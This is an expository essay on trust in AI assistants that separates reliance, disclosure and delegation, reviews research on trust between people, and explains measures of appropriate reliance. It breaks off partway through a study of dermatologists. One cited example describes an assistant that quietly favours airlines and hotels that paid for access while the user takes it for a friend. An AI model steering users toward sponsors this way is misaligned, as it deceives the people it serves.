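# Reliance, disclosure and delegation as separate forms of trust in AI assistants

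## Trust as an attitude, an intention and a behaviour

Researchers in psychology, human–computer interaction and the engineering of automated systems study trust in AI assistants, which are programs such as ChatGPT or Claude that answer questions in ordinary language and can also carry out tasks, such as sending a message or making a purchase. People show trust in an assistant in at least three ways. They act on what it says (reliance), they give it information about themselves or others that could do harm if misused (disclosure), and they authorise it to act for them (delegation). Questionnaires often reduce trust in a system to a single score. Whether one score can cover all three behaviours depends partly on what "trust" means, and researchers have used the word in several senses.

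### A new prescription

A doctor prescribes a new drug to a woman who already takes another one every day. She asks an AI assistant whether she can combine the two. She adds that she had a painkiller addiction some years ago, because she thinks it might matter. The assistant answers that the combination is safe. She lets it message her pharmacy, order the drug and pay with her card, and that evening she takes both pills.

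An error in the assistant's answer may make the user ill within hours. *Why we believe chatbots* (Jaidka and Cai, 2026) cites the case of a patient who spent weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning after following a chatbot's dietary suggestion.

The remark about the addiction puts her at risk even if the assistant's answer is perfect. A thief may break into the records of the operator, the company that runs the assistant, or the operator may use the information in a way she never had in mind. The damage might surface years later, and she might never trace it back to this conversation. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length study written mostly at Google, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) warn that excessive trust can lead users to disclose highly sensitive details to a system from which malicious actors could take them. They distinguish trust in the assistant from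 trust in its developer, which matters in the patient's case because a company whose assistant answers every medical question correctly can still handle medical data badly.

With the pharmacy, the risk is an unwanted action. The assistant might order three months' supply instead of one, or tell the pharmacist about the addiction when she never asked it to. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) distinguishes handing over a whole task from taking advice, since the system may plan the steps as well as carry them out. A user who receives advice only has to judge whether it is correct. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that once an agent has sent an email or changed a file, the user must also judge whether it should have acted at all.

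The patient's three acts are connected. She mentioned the addiction to get a safer answer, and keeping quiet would have protected her privacy but put her health at risk. So reliance and disclosure can occur in the same conversation because the task requires both, regardless of how she feels about the assistant.

### Three things that go by the name of trust

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on managers and employees. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. The trusting person expects the other party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control that party. This willingness is not yet an act. A patient may be willing to follow an assistant's advice about medication, but she takes a risk only when she swallows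 the pills.

Mayer and colleagues also proposed a rule for when willingness turns into action. A person acts if their level of trust, *T*, is greater than the perceived risk of the situation, *R*, which covers the gains and losses at stake apart from anything the person thinks about the other party. Under this rule, behaviour alone is not enough to infer how much a person trusts. Suppose the patient has a fixed level of trust in the assistant, which is greater than the risk she sees in asking about two common drugs but less than the risk she sees in revealing an addiction. She will ask about the drugs but not mention the addiction, so her reliance and her disclosure differ even though *T* is the same.

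Rousseau, Sitkin, Burt and colleagues (1998), in *Not so different after all*, compared how psychologists, economists and sociologists use the word "trust". They defined it as a state of mind in which a person intends to accept vulnerability because they expect good things of another's intentions or behaviour. They held that trust requires risk and interdependence, meaning that one party cannot get what it wants without the other. They stated that trust is neither a behaviour, such as cooperating, nor a choice, such as taking a risk.

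Their definition combines an expectation and an intention in one state, but a person can have one without the other. The patient may think the assistant is excellent on drug interactions and still have no intention of letting it use her bank card.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people come to depend on machines, pulled these elements apart. They borrowed a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Lee and See placed trust at the attitude. Mayer and colleagues had placed it at the intention, and a few other writers put it at the behaviour, so studies of "trust" can measure quite different things. Separate names avoid the muddle:

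- A *trust attitude* is a person's positive expectations of the assistant, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire.
- A *trust intention* is a stated willingness to make oneself vulnerable to the assistant in a particular way, as in "I would let it pay for my medicine".
- A *trusting behaviour* is something a person does that exposes them to harm if the assistant, or whoever runs it, lets them down. Reliance, disclosure and delegation are all trusting behaviours.

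Many things can stop an attitude of trust from leading to action. Lee and See give the example of operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. People can also act as if they trust someone without having that attitude. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who appears to trust a colleague only because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal.

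Something similar happens with AI. Jaidka and Cai cite a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in which two thirds said they used AI regularly and fewer than half were willing to trust it. That gap is suggestive, but regular use is a weak measure of trusting behaviour, since someone who has a chatbot tidy up an email risks very little. In the interviews in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more but relied more on AI, which was always available and spared them the awkwardness of asking a person. Students described AI as "terrible at math" and as the "only option" for someone stuck at two in the morning. Such interviews show that trust and reliance can differ and give a plausible reason why, but they cannot establish how common this is.

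Attitudes can still be useful evidence of behaviour. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites research in which people's reported trust was a main driver of how much they delegated, and other research in which reported trust and actual reliance diverged. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about AI use, reports that a three-item trust scale predicted people's intention to rely on a system. But that intention was also measured by questionnaire, so the result does not test whether intention leads to behaviour.

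Mayer and colleagues wanted researchers to measure risk-taking as actual behaviour, and to count monitoring as a sign that a person isn't taking a risk. By their standard, a patient who reads the assistant's answer and then rings the pharmacist to check it has hardly taken a risk on the assistant.

### What makes trust deserved

Attitude, intention and behaviour are all aspects of a person's trust. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities of the assistant and its operator that would make that trust deserved. A fluent, confident answer can raise a patient's trust without making the assistant more trustworthy.

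Mayer and colleagues reviewed about two dozen earlier accounts of what leads people to trust and reduced them to three grounds. *Ability* is the set of skills that lets someone perform well in a particular domain. *Benevolence* is how much they want to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any profit to themselves. *Integrity* is adherence to principles that the person trusting them finds acceptable. The model concerns how people perceive these qualities, and those perceptions can be mistaken.

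Each ground can vary independently of the others. Mayer and colleagues imagine a manager of great ability and well-known integrity, and ask whether an employee would confide in that manager about mistakes and shortcomings. They answer that the employee might not, because a manager with no particular attachment to the employee might use the information to help the company at the employee's expense. A patient telling a company's software about an old addiction is in much the same position. Her question about the two drugs calls mainly for ability, but pharmacological skill doesn't protect what she has confided. The payment calls for a different ability, carrying out an order correctly, and for some assurance that the assistant is acting in her interest.

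It is odd to speak of a program's benevolence, and some philosophers hold that people can rely on software but cannot trust it. Lee and See adapted the grounds for trust to machines and renamed them. *Performance* is what the automation does and how reliably. *Process* is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose*, their counterpart to benevolence, is why its designers built it. Any good or bad will therefore belongs to the people behind the machine. In an example from Gabriel and colleagues, a user may think of an assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit the user's tastes, but the assistant is working as designed when it favours airlines and hotels that have paid for access.

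These grounds lead to conflicting predictions about whether the three behaviours should move together. Ability is specific to a domain. An employee trusted with technical analysis may be the wrong person to send to an important customer, which is why Mayer and colleagues insist that the question "Do you trust them?" needs a second one, "trust them to do what?" By that reasoning, good medical answers should give the patient little reason to hand over her card. But a belief that the operator is honest and well-meaning supports all three behaviours. So does what Mayer and colleagues call *propensity to trust*, a stable trait that makes some people readier than others to trust anybody. The theory allows for either propensity or judgments of ability to dominate. If propensity does, people who rely a lot will also tend to disclose and delegate a lot, whereas the link will be weak if judgments of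 ability do.

### Calibration

More trust is an improvement only where people trust too little. Lee and See open with examples of both too much trust and too little. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits.

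Lee and See use *calibration* for the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and it leads people to use the system where it fails. Distrust is trust that falls short of that capability, and it leads people to reject help that would have served them. For the patient, overtrust means taking a dangerous combination of medicines, and distrust means going without a medicine she needs. A friendlier tone or a more confident style might raise her trust without making the assistant more capable. She needs *appropriate reliance*, which means following the assistant when it is right and not when it is wrong.

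High trust does not necessarily indicate carelessness. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers, when the automation's reliability stayed constant. They suggest this may be because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using. *Beyond AI Literacy* makes the general point that neither a high nor a low trust score can establish good judgment.

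Lee and See use two further terms to describe how finely a person's trust follows the facts. *Resolution* is how well trust reflects differences in capability, so it is poor if a large improvement in a system barely changes a user's trust. *Functional specificity* is how far trust distinguishes between the parts of a system. Suppose an assistant deserves 9 out of 10 for its answers about drugs, 3 for the way its operator keeps data and 6 for its handling of payments. A patient who gives it 6 for everything is right on average, but she discounts good medical answers and confides too much.

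Experience will correct some of these errors sooner than others. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, the outcome of each risk a person takes changes their view of the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity, and so how much they trust that party next time. A patient discovers a wrong order at the pharmacy counter and may notice a bad drug combination from her symptoms. She may never learn of a leak, so she can go on confiding in a careless operator for years.

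### One number or several

Nicole Gillespie's questionnaire, developed for research on trust between people, measures reliance and disclosure separately. The alternative is a *composite score*, which averages answers about several trusting behaviours into one number. The simplest version is (*r* + *d* + *g*)/3, where *r*, *d* and *g* are the ratings for reliance, disclosure and delegation.

Such a score is a fair summary if people who are high on one rating are usually high on the others, and if whatever changes one rating changes the rest in the same direction. The first condition can hold without the second. Trusting people might score high on all three ratings and wary people low on all three, and then news of a data breach might cut *d* sharply while *r* and *g* hardly move. An evaluator who saw only the average would record a modest fall in trust and could not tell that it came from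 disclosure. We therefore need evidence on whether reliance, disclosure and delegation vary together, both across people and when circumstances change, closely enough for one number to represent them.

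## Reliance and disclosure in research on trust between people

Organisational psychologists studied what people tell their colleagues, and what work they leave to them, decades before anyone could confide in an AI assistant. Zand (1972), in *Trust and Managerial Problem Solving*, tied trust to information flow, influence and control. On this view, a manager who trusts a group tells it awkward facts, lets other people's arguments change a decision, and does not supervise the group closely.

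Zand gave groups of business executives the same facts about a difficult manufacturing and marketing problem. Briefings led half the groups to expect trusting behaviour and the other half to expect untrusting behaviour. The high-trust groups exchanged more realistic information, clarified their goals better, searched more widely for solutions and were more committed to carrying them out. Frankness and commitment rose together, but the briefings changed trust as a whole, so the study doesn't show whether one can change without the other. Testing that requires changing one reason for trusting while leaving the others alone.

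The same behaviours came together in online shopping. *Trust in E-Commerce Vendors* (McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar, 2000), a plan for an experiment, cites a finding that almost 95% of consumers had at some time refused to give personal information to a website. Of those, 63% said they did not trust whoever was collecting it. The researchers planned to use a legal advice website and have students imagine a broken air conditioner and a landlord who ignored their calls. They chose advice over ordinary shopping because it involves a further kind of trust. A customer who buys a CD worries about card details and delivery, whereas someone who follows legal or medical advice also risks being sued or harming their health.

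In their later paper, *Developing and Validating Trust Measures for e-Commerce* (2002), they held that trust makes consumers comfortable sharing personal information, making purchases and acting on a vendor's advice. The plan had grouped all three decisions under "trusting intention". That grouping makes sense for a vendor who wants to know whether a visitor will do business at all, but it is less useful for predicting whether a visitor will follow the advice while withholding their name.

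### Gillespie's inventory

Gillespie presented her questionnaire, the Behavioral Trust Inventory, at a management conference in 2003, when researchers already had many ways to measure trust. In *Measuring trust in organisational research*, McEvily and Tortoriello (2010) counted 129 different measures in 171 papers published over 48 years and called the state of the art "rudimentary and highly fragmented". Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006) point out in *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development* that researchers often defined trust as an intention, the willingness to be vulnerable, but measured an attitude by asking only whether the other person seemed trustworthy.

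Laboratory games cannot separate reliance from disclosure. Researchers treat a cooperative move in these games as a sign of trust. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two players each choose whether to cooperate or to betray the other. A player with only those two moves cannot rely on someone without confiding in them.

Gillespie grouped the behaviours by which people make themselves vulnerable at work into reliance and disclosure, and wrote five items for each. Reliance means a willingness to depend on another person's work-related skills and knowledge, and disclosure means a willingness to share sensitive information about work or oneself. Employees rate each item from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). One reliance item is about depending on a leader "to back you up in difficult situations", and one disclosure item is "How willing are you to share your personal feelings with your leader?"

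Reliance in Gillespie's inventory covers more than acting on what someone says. It includes delegating tasks and granting autonomy, and one item is about depending on a person to handle an important issue on one's behalf. A patient who has an AI assistant order her medicine would count as relying on it. The inventory has no separate scale for delegation, so it cannot be used to test whether delegation is a third dimension of trust.

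Heyns and Rothmann (2015) report in *Dimensionality of trust* that Gillespie tested the inventory on further samples and found support for its construct validity (the items measure what they should), its divergent validity (the scores differ from those for neighbouring concepts) and its predictive validity. Reliability, a figure from 0 to 1 for how consistently people answer the items in a scale, ranged from 0.90 to 0.93. The correlation between reliance and disclosure was between 0.61 and 0.71 across the samples.

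### Four tests

A correlation of 0.6 or 0.7 does not decide the matter by itself. One reader will see two versions of the same thing, and another will see two things that often occur together. It is also easy to multiply kinds of trust without end. Lewicki and colleagues imagine someone who trusts their spouse with the children but not with the sports car, because the spouse is hopeless with a manual gearbox. Nobody would want a separate dimension of trust for gearboxes. Two behaviours have a better claim to be separate dimensions if they pass four tests:

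- The correlation between them stays well below 1 after a correction for measurement error.
- Two underlying factors account for people's answers better than one factor does.
- They have different causes.
- They have different consequences.

The correction matters because random error makes two scales look less alike than they are. People misread an item or hesitate between a 5 and a 6, and such slips pull the correlation towards zero even if the same willingness lies behind both scales. Suppose that each score is a true value plus an error, and that the errors are unrelated to the true values and to one another. The errors then widen the spread of scores on each scale but add nothing to what the scales have in common. Reliability is the share of a scale's variance that comes from true values, so this formula removes the effect of the errors:

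corrected *r* = observed *r* / √(reliability of one scale × reliability of the other)

Dividing the lowest correlation in Gillespie's samples by the highest reliability gives 0.61/0.93, or about 0.66. Dividing the highest correlation by the lowest reliability gives 0.71/0.90, or about 0.79. Squaring these figures shows that reliance and disclosure share between 43% and 62% of their variance. There is no agreed cut-off for "well below 1", but the two scales are not duplicates, because each leaves around half the variance in the other unexplained.

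Heyns and Rothmann tested whether reliance and disclosure are separate factors by giving the inventory to 539 employees of three large companies in South Africa, who rated their direct leaders. They left out one disclosure item because it had caused problems in earlier South African work. They compared several statistical models of the answers and preferred one with separate factors for reliance and disclosure, which fitted well. The alternatives included a model with a single trust factor behind all nine items.

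This is an easy test to pass. A one-factor model is a two-factor model whose factors correlate perfectly, so the two-factor model always fits the answers at least as well. With several hundred respondents, even a slight departure from a perfect correlation will show up as a better fit.

The survey gave much weaker support for the idea that reliance and disclosure have different causes. Gillespie had expected beliefs about a person's ability to matter more for reliance, and beliefs about their benevolence to matter more for disclosure. Heyns and Rothmann found only a slightly stronger link between ability and reliance, and no matching link between benevolence and disclosure. But their data could hardly have revealed a difference, because employees' ratings of a leader's ability, benevolence and integrity correlated at between 0.78 and 0.91. Employees who thought a leader was able mostly thought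 the leader was kind and honest too.

An employee's general opinion of the leader seems to matter more than a trusting temperament in linking reliance to disclosure. Heyns and Rothmann found only small correlations between propensity to trust and either behaviour, and propensity had no significant direct effect once they accounted for how trustworthy employees thought the leader was. However, their propensity scale was weak.

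On average, these employees had reported to the same leader for more than ten years. Disposition to trust may matter more with a stranger. Heyns and Rothmann cite research by Gill, Boies, Finegan and McNally (2005) in which it correlated with the intention to trust when information about the other person was ambiguous, but not when it was clear. A new user of an unfamiliar assistant is probably closer to the ambiguous case.

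### Competence and an emotional bond

Experiments can include kinds of colleague that are missing from surveys. *Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions* (Gill, Vreeker-Williamson and colleagues, 2024) reports three such experiments, which use McAllister's 1995 distinction between two trust attitudes. *Cognition-based trust* rests on judgments that someone is competent and dependable, while *affect-based trust* rests on feelings of care and an emotional bond. According to *I Think You Are Trustworthy, Need I Say More?*, cognition-based trust comes earlier because a bond needs more contact to develop.

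Some researchers doubt that the two attitudes are distinct. Lewicki and colleagues describe questionnaire studies by Cummings and Bromiley and by Clark and Payne in which answers about thoughts were practically indistinguishable from answers about feelings. Gill and colleagues instead changed each attitude separately to see its effects.

In Study 1, each student imagined being a leading consultant at an architecture firm, with an important project to finish and growing demands at home. A junior consultant called Peter would help. Gill and colleagues randomly assigned each student one of four descriptions of Peter. Students read that he was either competent (an A average, effective work, usually on time) or incompetent (a C average, poor work, often late). They also read either that they liked him and he really listened, or that they disliked him and he didn't really listen.

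The students then rated their willingness to take ten risks in scenarios that Gill and colleagues had based on Gillespie's items. One reliance scenario involved letting Peter give a presentation in their place, and one disclosure scenario involved telling him that trouble with their partner was affecting their work.

Study 2 used the same design with new descriptions and a colleague called John. For Study 3, Gill and colleagues recruited full-time workers in North America and asked each to write about a real colleague of one of the four types, such as a caring friend who made careless mistakes. The workers then imagined working with that colleague on a demanding project.

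The table gives the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average ratings of two groups divided by the typical spread of ratings within the groups. Gill and colleagues count effects above 0.80 as large. "Competence" compares high with low cognition-based trust, and "bond" compares high with low affect-based trust.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 224 students | 238 students | 354 full-time workers |
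| Colleague | Fictional | Fictional | Real |
| Effect of competence on reliance | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.87 |
| Effect of competence on disclosure | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Effect of bond on reliance | 0.48 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Effect of bond on disclosure | 1.31 | 1.02 | 1.98 |
| Rating scale | 1 to 9 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Average reliance: competent without bond / bond without competence | 5.56 / 5.30 | 3.37 / 3.39 | 3.64 / 2.70 |
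| Average disclosure: competent without bond / bond without competence | 4.12 / 5.80 | 2.88 / 3.46 | 2.13 / 3.47 |

In all three studies, competence affected reliance far more than it affected disclosure, while a bond had a large effect on disclosure. In Study 1, competence made almost no difference to disclosure, which had an average rating of 5.08 for a competent Peter and 5.11 for an incompetent one. The competence descriptions changed cognition-based trust about as much as the bond descriptions changed affect-based trust, so these differences do not come from one description being much stronger than the other.

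A bond also made people more willing to rely on the colleague. Part of this effect may arise because participants also judged a likeable colleague to be more competent, by 0.38, 0.54 and 0.85 standard deviations in the three studies. Gill et al. had rewritten the descriptions for Study 2 partly to remove this spillover, but it persisted.

The wording of Study 2 has another weakness. Students in the high-bond groups read that they felt comfortable sharing their ideas with John, which comes close to telling them how to answer the disclosure questions. But a bond affected disclosure less in Study 2 than in the other two studies, so this wording cannot explain the general pattern.

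### When competence and a bond conflict

The last two rows of the table compare a competent colleague with whom the participant has no bond and an incompetent one whom the participant likes. Gill and colleagues predicted that people would be equally willing to rely on either. They reasoned that leaving work to someone is a fairly modest risk, so one good reason for trust should be enough. They considered disclosure riskier and expected it to require a bond.

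The prediction about disclosure held in all three studies. In Study 3, when workers had no bond with a colleague, they were hardly more willing to confide in a competent one (2.13) than in an incompetent one (1.83), and the difference was not statistically significant.

The two colleagues received similar reliance ratings in Studies 1 and 2, and Gill et al. concluded that a bond can replace competence. That conclusion is a little too strong for Study 1, where the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.13 to 0.60 standard deviations, which is also consistent with a moderate advantage for the competent colleague.

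The finding did not hold in Study 3. Workers were a standard deviation more willing to rely on a competent colleague they did not like than on an incompetent friend, and competence affected reliance more than two and a half times as strongly as a bond did. Gill and colleagues suggest that thinking of an actual person made the consequences of bad work easier to picture. They still conclude that a bond can mostly substitute for competence, and that affect-based trust is the more consequential of the two. Study 3 should carry more weight than that conclusion gives it, because its participants were working adults judging people they had worked with.

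Study 3 also shows that a composite score can hide differences between reliance and disclosure. For the competent colleague without a bond, the average of the two is (3.64 + 2.13)/2, or about 2.9. For the incompetent friend, it is (2.70 + 3.47)/2, or about 3.1. These averages are close on a five-point scale, yet the workers were more willing to hand work to the competent colleague and more willing to tell secrets to the incompetent friend.

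A single level of trust cannot explain this reversal. Under the rule of Mayer and colleagues, one behaviour can require more trust than the other, but the more trusted colleague should still receive at least as much of both. In Study 3, the competent colleague received more reliance but less disclosure. To explain this with a single level of trust, one would have to assume that the risks differed between the colleagues, but Mayer and colleagues define risk to exclude opinions of the other party.

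### Correcting for measurement error

The observed correlation between reliance and disclosure was almost the same in all three studies: 0.50, 0.51 and 0.49. It would be natural to conclude that the two were equally distinct each time. But the scales in the student studies were much less reliable, with 0.67 for reliance and 0.71 for disclosure in Study 1, against 0.91 for both in Study 3. The correction gives:

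- Study 1: 0.50/√(0.67 × 0.71) = 0.50/0.69, or a little under 0.73
- Study 2: 0.51/√(0.69 × 0.73) = 0.51/0.71, or about 0.72
- Study 3: 0.49/√(0.91 × 0.91) = 0.49/0.91, or about 0.54

Much of the apparent separation in the student studies was therefore noise. Reliance and disclosure share about half their variance in those studies, compared with 29% in Study 3. A worker in Study 3 who was one standard deviation above average in willingness to rely would probably be only about half a standard deviation above average in willingness to disclose. Even the upper limits of the 95% confidence intervals for the correlation, corrected in the same way, are below 1. They are about 0.86 in Study 1 and 0.63 in Study 3, so the margin in Study 1 is not wide.

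None of these figures is a good estimate of how closely reliance and disclosure are related in an ordinary office. Gill and colleagues made incompetent friends and competent strangers about as common as competent friends and incompetent strangers. Real colleagues are less evenly mixed, since people tend to like those they find competent and to think well of the work of those they like. Gillespie's corrected range of 0.66 to 0.79 is probably a better guide to the relationship. The experiments better show what happens when one reason for trust changes and the other stays the same.

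The formula can also err in either direction. It assumes that errors in the two ratings are unrelated, but participants rated both behaviours in one sitting and on the same response scale. Someone who habitually picks high numbers will push both ratings up, which makes reliance and disclosure look more closely related than they are. On the other hand, the five scenarios in each scale differ, so if someone would tell a colleague about a mistake but not about a divorce, the formula will treat that real difference as random error.

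Trust attitudes also overlap with intentions. Affect-based trust and willingness to disclose correlated at 0.86 in Study 3, or 0.94 after the same correction. This may be because McAllister's questionnaire for affect-based trust already partly measures confiding. One item asks whether the colleague would respond with care to someone who shared their problems, so the questionnaire barely separates the feeling of trust from the willingness to disclose. The experimental effects do not depend on the questionnaire, because Gill and colleagues formed their groups by assigning descriptions rather than by sorting people on their answers.

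### Imagined risks and human colleagues

Participants in these experiments only reported whether they intended to hand over a project or confide a problem, so they could say they trusted Peter without risking any harm from his carelessness. Gill and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time and record what they do. The gap between intention and behaviour may differ in size between reliance and disclosure. For example, it is easier to say that one would tell a friend about a failing marriage than to begin the conversation.

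There is less evidence on whether reliance and disclosure have different consequences than on any of the other tests. Gill and colleagues cite research on supervisors by Lam, Loi and Leong (2013) as support for a difference. Their own experiments measure only willingness to rely or disclose, so they provide no evidence about the consequences.

Gill and colleagues also acknowledge a confound in their scenarios, since all the reliance scenarios are about work and most of the disclosure scenarios are about private life. Part of the split between reliance and disclosure could therefore reflect the difference between work and private life. Peter's competence at architecture is an obvious reason to let him present a design, but not to tell him about a quarrel at home. His competence might matter much more to disclosure if the secret were a mistake in the drawings that he could help to fix. A fairer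 comparison would include reliance in private matters and disclosure of professional secrets.

This confound matters particularly for AI assistants because users often disclose things to get better help, as the patient did with her addiction. She had reason to tell the assistant because it was competent, whereas Peter had no comparable use for news of a quarrel. Competence may therefore affect disclosure to an assistant more than it affected disclosure to Peter, but finding out requires surveys and experiments with AI users.

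A bond may also be a weaker reason to confide in an assistant than in a friend. A friend's goodwill is some evidence that the friend will keep a secret, since the friend decides whom to tell. A user may feel similar warmth towards an assistant, but the company that runs it decides how long to keep the conversation and who may read it.

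## Reliance, or acting on what the assistant says

Reliance on a machine is easier to observe than reliance on a colleague because a researcher can give hundreds of people the same computer-generated advice and record who follows it.

Reliance means accepting or acting on what an assistant says. It is narrower than use, since a patient who checks every answer with a pharmacist may use the assistant a great deal but relies on it very little. Automation researchers use the word *dependence* more broadly, for any way of letting a machine guide behaviour, including taking its silence to mean that all is well.

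### False alarms and silence

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways people and automation fail together. *Misuse* is relying on automation too much, so that operators stop monitoring it properly or make biased decisions. *Disuse* is neglecting automation that would have helped. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the people who have to work with the machine, which can push operators into misuse or disuse.

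They held that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers forget how rare the danger is. Suppose that one valve in 1,000 is faulty. Even an alarm that catches every fault and goes off for only 2% of sound valves will, over 1,000 valves, sound once for a real fault and about 20 times for sound valves, so roughly 95% of its alarms are false. An operator who correctly learns that the alarm is usually wrong, and so ignores it, will also ignore the one real fault.

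The same operator could still trust the alarm completely when it is quiet. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) gave students a detection task that resembled running a production line, with a warning indicator to help them. The students partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were, but kept responding even to uninformative ones. Meyer suggested from these results that trust in a warning system may have two dimensions. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance*, in a narrower sense than usual, is refraining from action while it stays silent.

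Meyer worked out in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) that the two responses should have different causes. Compliance should depend on the share of alarms that are genuine, and reliance on silence should depend on the share of silences that are safe. In the valve example, these shares are about 5% and 100%.

People do not fully separate compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is assuming all is well when it is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether false alarms do more harm than missed dangers. In work published the following year, they found that false alarms reduced both responses, while misses reduced only reliance. Operators who have heard too many false alarms seem to lose confidence in the whole system.

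Users of an AI assistant may act on a warning or on the absence of one. The assistant may warn a patient that two drugs interact, or it may explain how to take them without mentioning alcohol, and she may conclude that a glass of wine is safe. If it attaches a caution to every answer, she will probably learn to skip the cautions, but that needn't affect what she assumes when it raises no concern. Reliance may therefore be more than one form of trust. The usual measures of reliance on AI require explicit advice, so they cannot detect what people infer from an omission.

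### Measures of reliance

Most experiments borrow a procedure from research on human advisers, in which a participant answers a question, sees the advice and then answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found this two-step procedure in 20 of them. It allows three simple measures, the first two of which appear in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023):

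- *Agreement rate* = final answers that match the advice / all answers
- *Switch rate* = answers changed to match the advice / first answers that differed from the advice
- *Weight of advice* = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Weight of advice suits numerical answers. If someone guesses that a repair will cost £200, the AI says £300 and the person settles on £250, the weight is 50/100, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it in full, and a negative number means they moved away from it. The measure is undefined if the first answer already equals the advice.

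None of these measures takes account of whether the advice was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two that do:

- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

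Both leave out every case where the person's first answer matches the advice. If a doctor and an AI both call a mole malignant from the start, nobody can tell whether the AI influenced the doctor's final answer.

An example shows why the extra measures are worth having. Anna and Ben each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions with an assistant that is right on 80 of them. Each person's first answers are right on 60. In 60 cases their first answer matches the assistant's (50 times both are right and 10 times both are wrong), and they keep it. Where their first answer differs from the assistant's, the assistant is right 30 times and they are right 10 times.

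| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected (RAIR) | 24 of 30 = 0.8 | 30 of 30 = 1.0 |
| Right answers kept (RSR) | 3 of 10 = 0.3 | 9 of 10 = 0.9 |
| Switch rate | 31 of 40 = 0.775 | 31 of 40 = 0.775 |
| Agreement rate | 91 of 100 = 0.91 | 91 of 100 = 0.91 |
| Final answers right | 77 | 89 |

Anna and Ben have the same agreement rate and the same switch rate, but Ben gets 12 more answers right. Anna would have done better, with 80 right, if she had copied the assistant every time. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform either one alone, and only Ben meets that standard.

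RAIR and RSR need to be read together, because someone who never changes an answer has a perfect RSR of 1 but a RAIR of 0, and someone who always gives way has the reverse. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which adapts the measures to answers from language models, therefore adds a ratio, RAIR/(1 − RSR). This is the rate at which people give way to right advice divided by the rate at which they give way to wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means a person gives way as readily to wrong advice as to right advice. Anna's ratio is 0.8/0.7, or about 1.1, and Ben's is 1.0/0.1, or 10.

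How often someone follows advice is separate from how well they can tell good advice from bad. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses "reliance" to mean only the probability of following a recommendation. It argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance can lead to contradictions because it lacks a statistical foundation.

The distinction changes how to interpret an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, who asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, and the AI's advice was right on half of them. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw the words that had most influenced the AI.

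In the group without explanations, people gave way to right advice in 29.6% of cases (the RAIR) and to wrong advice in 28.1% (an RSR of 71.9%), a ratio of 1.05. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but these participants mostly stuck to their first answers whether the advice was right or wrong. With explanations, people gave way to right advice in 38.9% of cases and to wrong advice in 30.6%, a ratio of about 1.3. That is a modest improvement, and the rise in RAIR was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.05).

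Participants also filled in a 1-to-7 trust questionnaire. The average was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them. If the rise in RAIR is real, explanations changed what people did without changing their trust attitude.

### How well stated trust predicts reliance

Researchers have often treated questionnaires and behaviour as interchangeable measures of trust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, give the example of two teams that set out to measure trust in an algorithm. Lai and Tan counted how often people followed its predictions, and Cheng and colleagues used a survey.

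Most of the evidence comes from novices, who took part in 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis. For *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) instead recruited 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. Each doctor rated 24 pictures of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). The doctor then saw a rating from a simulated AI and could move the slider. The researchers told the doctors that the AI was 80% accurate and made it wrong on 5 of the 24 pictures. Afterwards, the doctors answered five questions about their trust in the system.

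The AI's advice barely improved the doctors' accuracy, which rose from 63.9% to 64.9% of cases. Copying the AI every time would have given them 79%. Their RAIR was 10.0% (139 of 1,384 cases) and their RSR was 85.6% (487 of 569).

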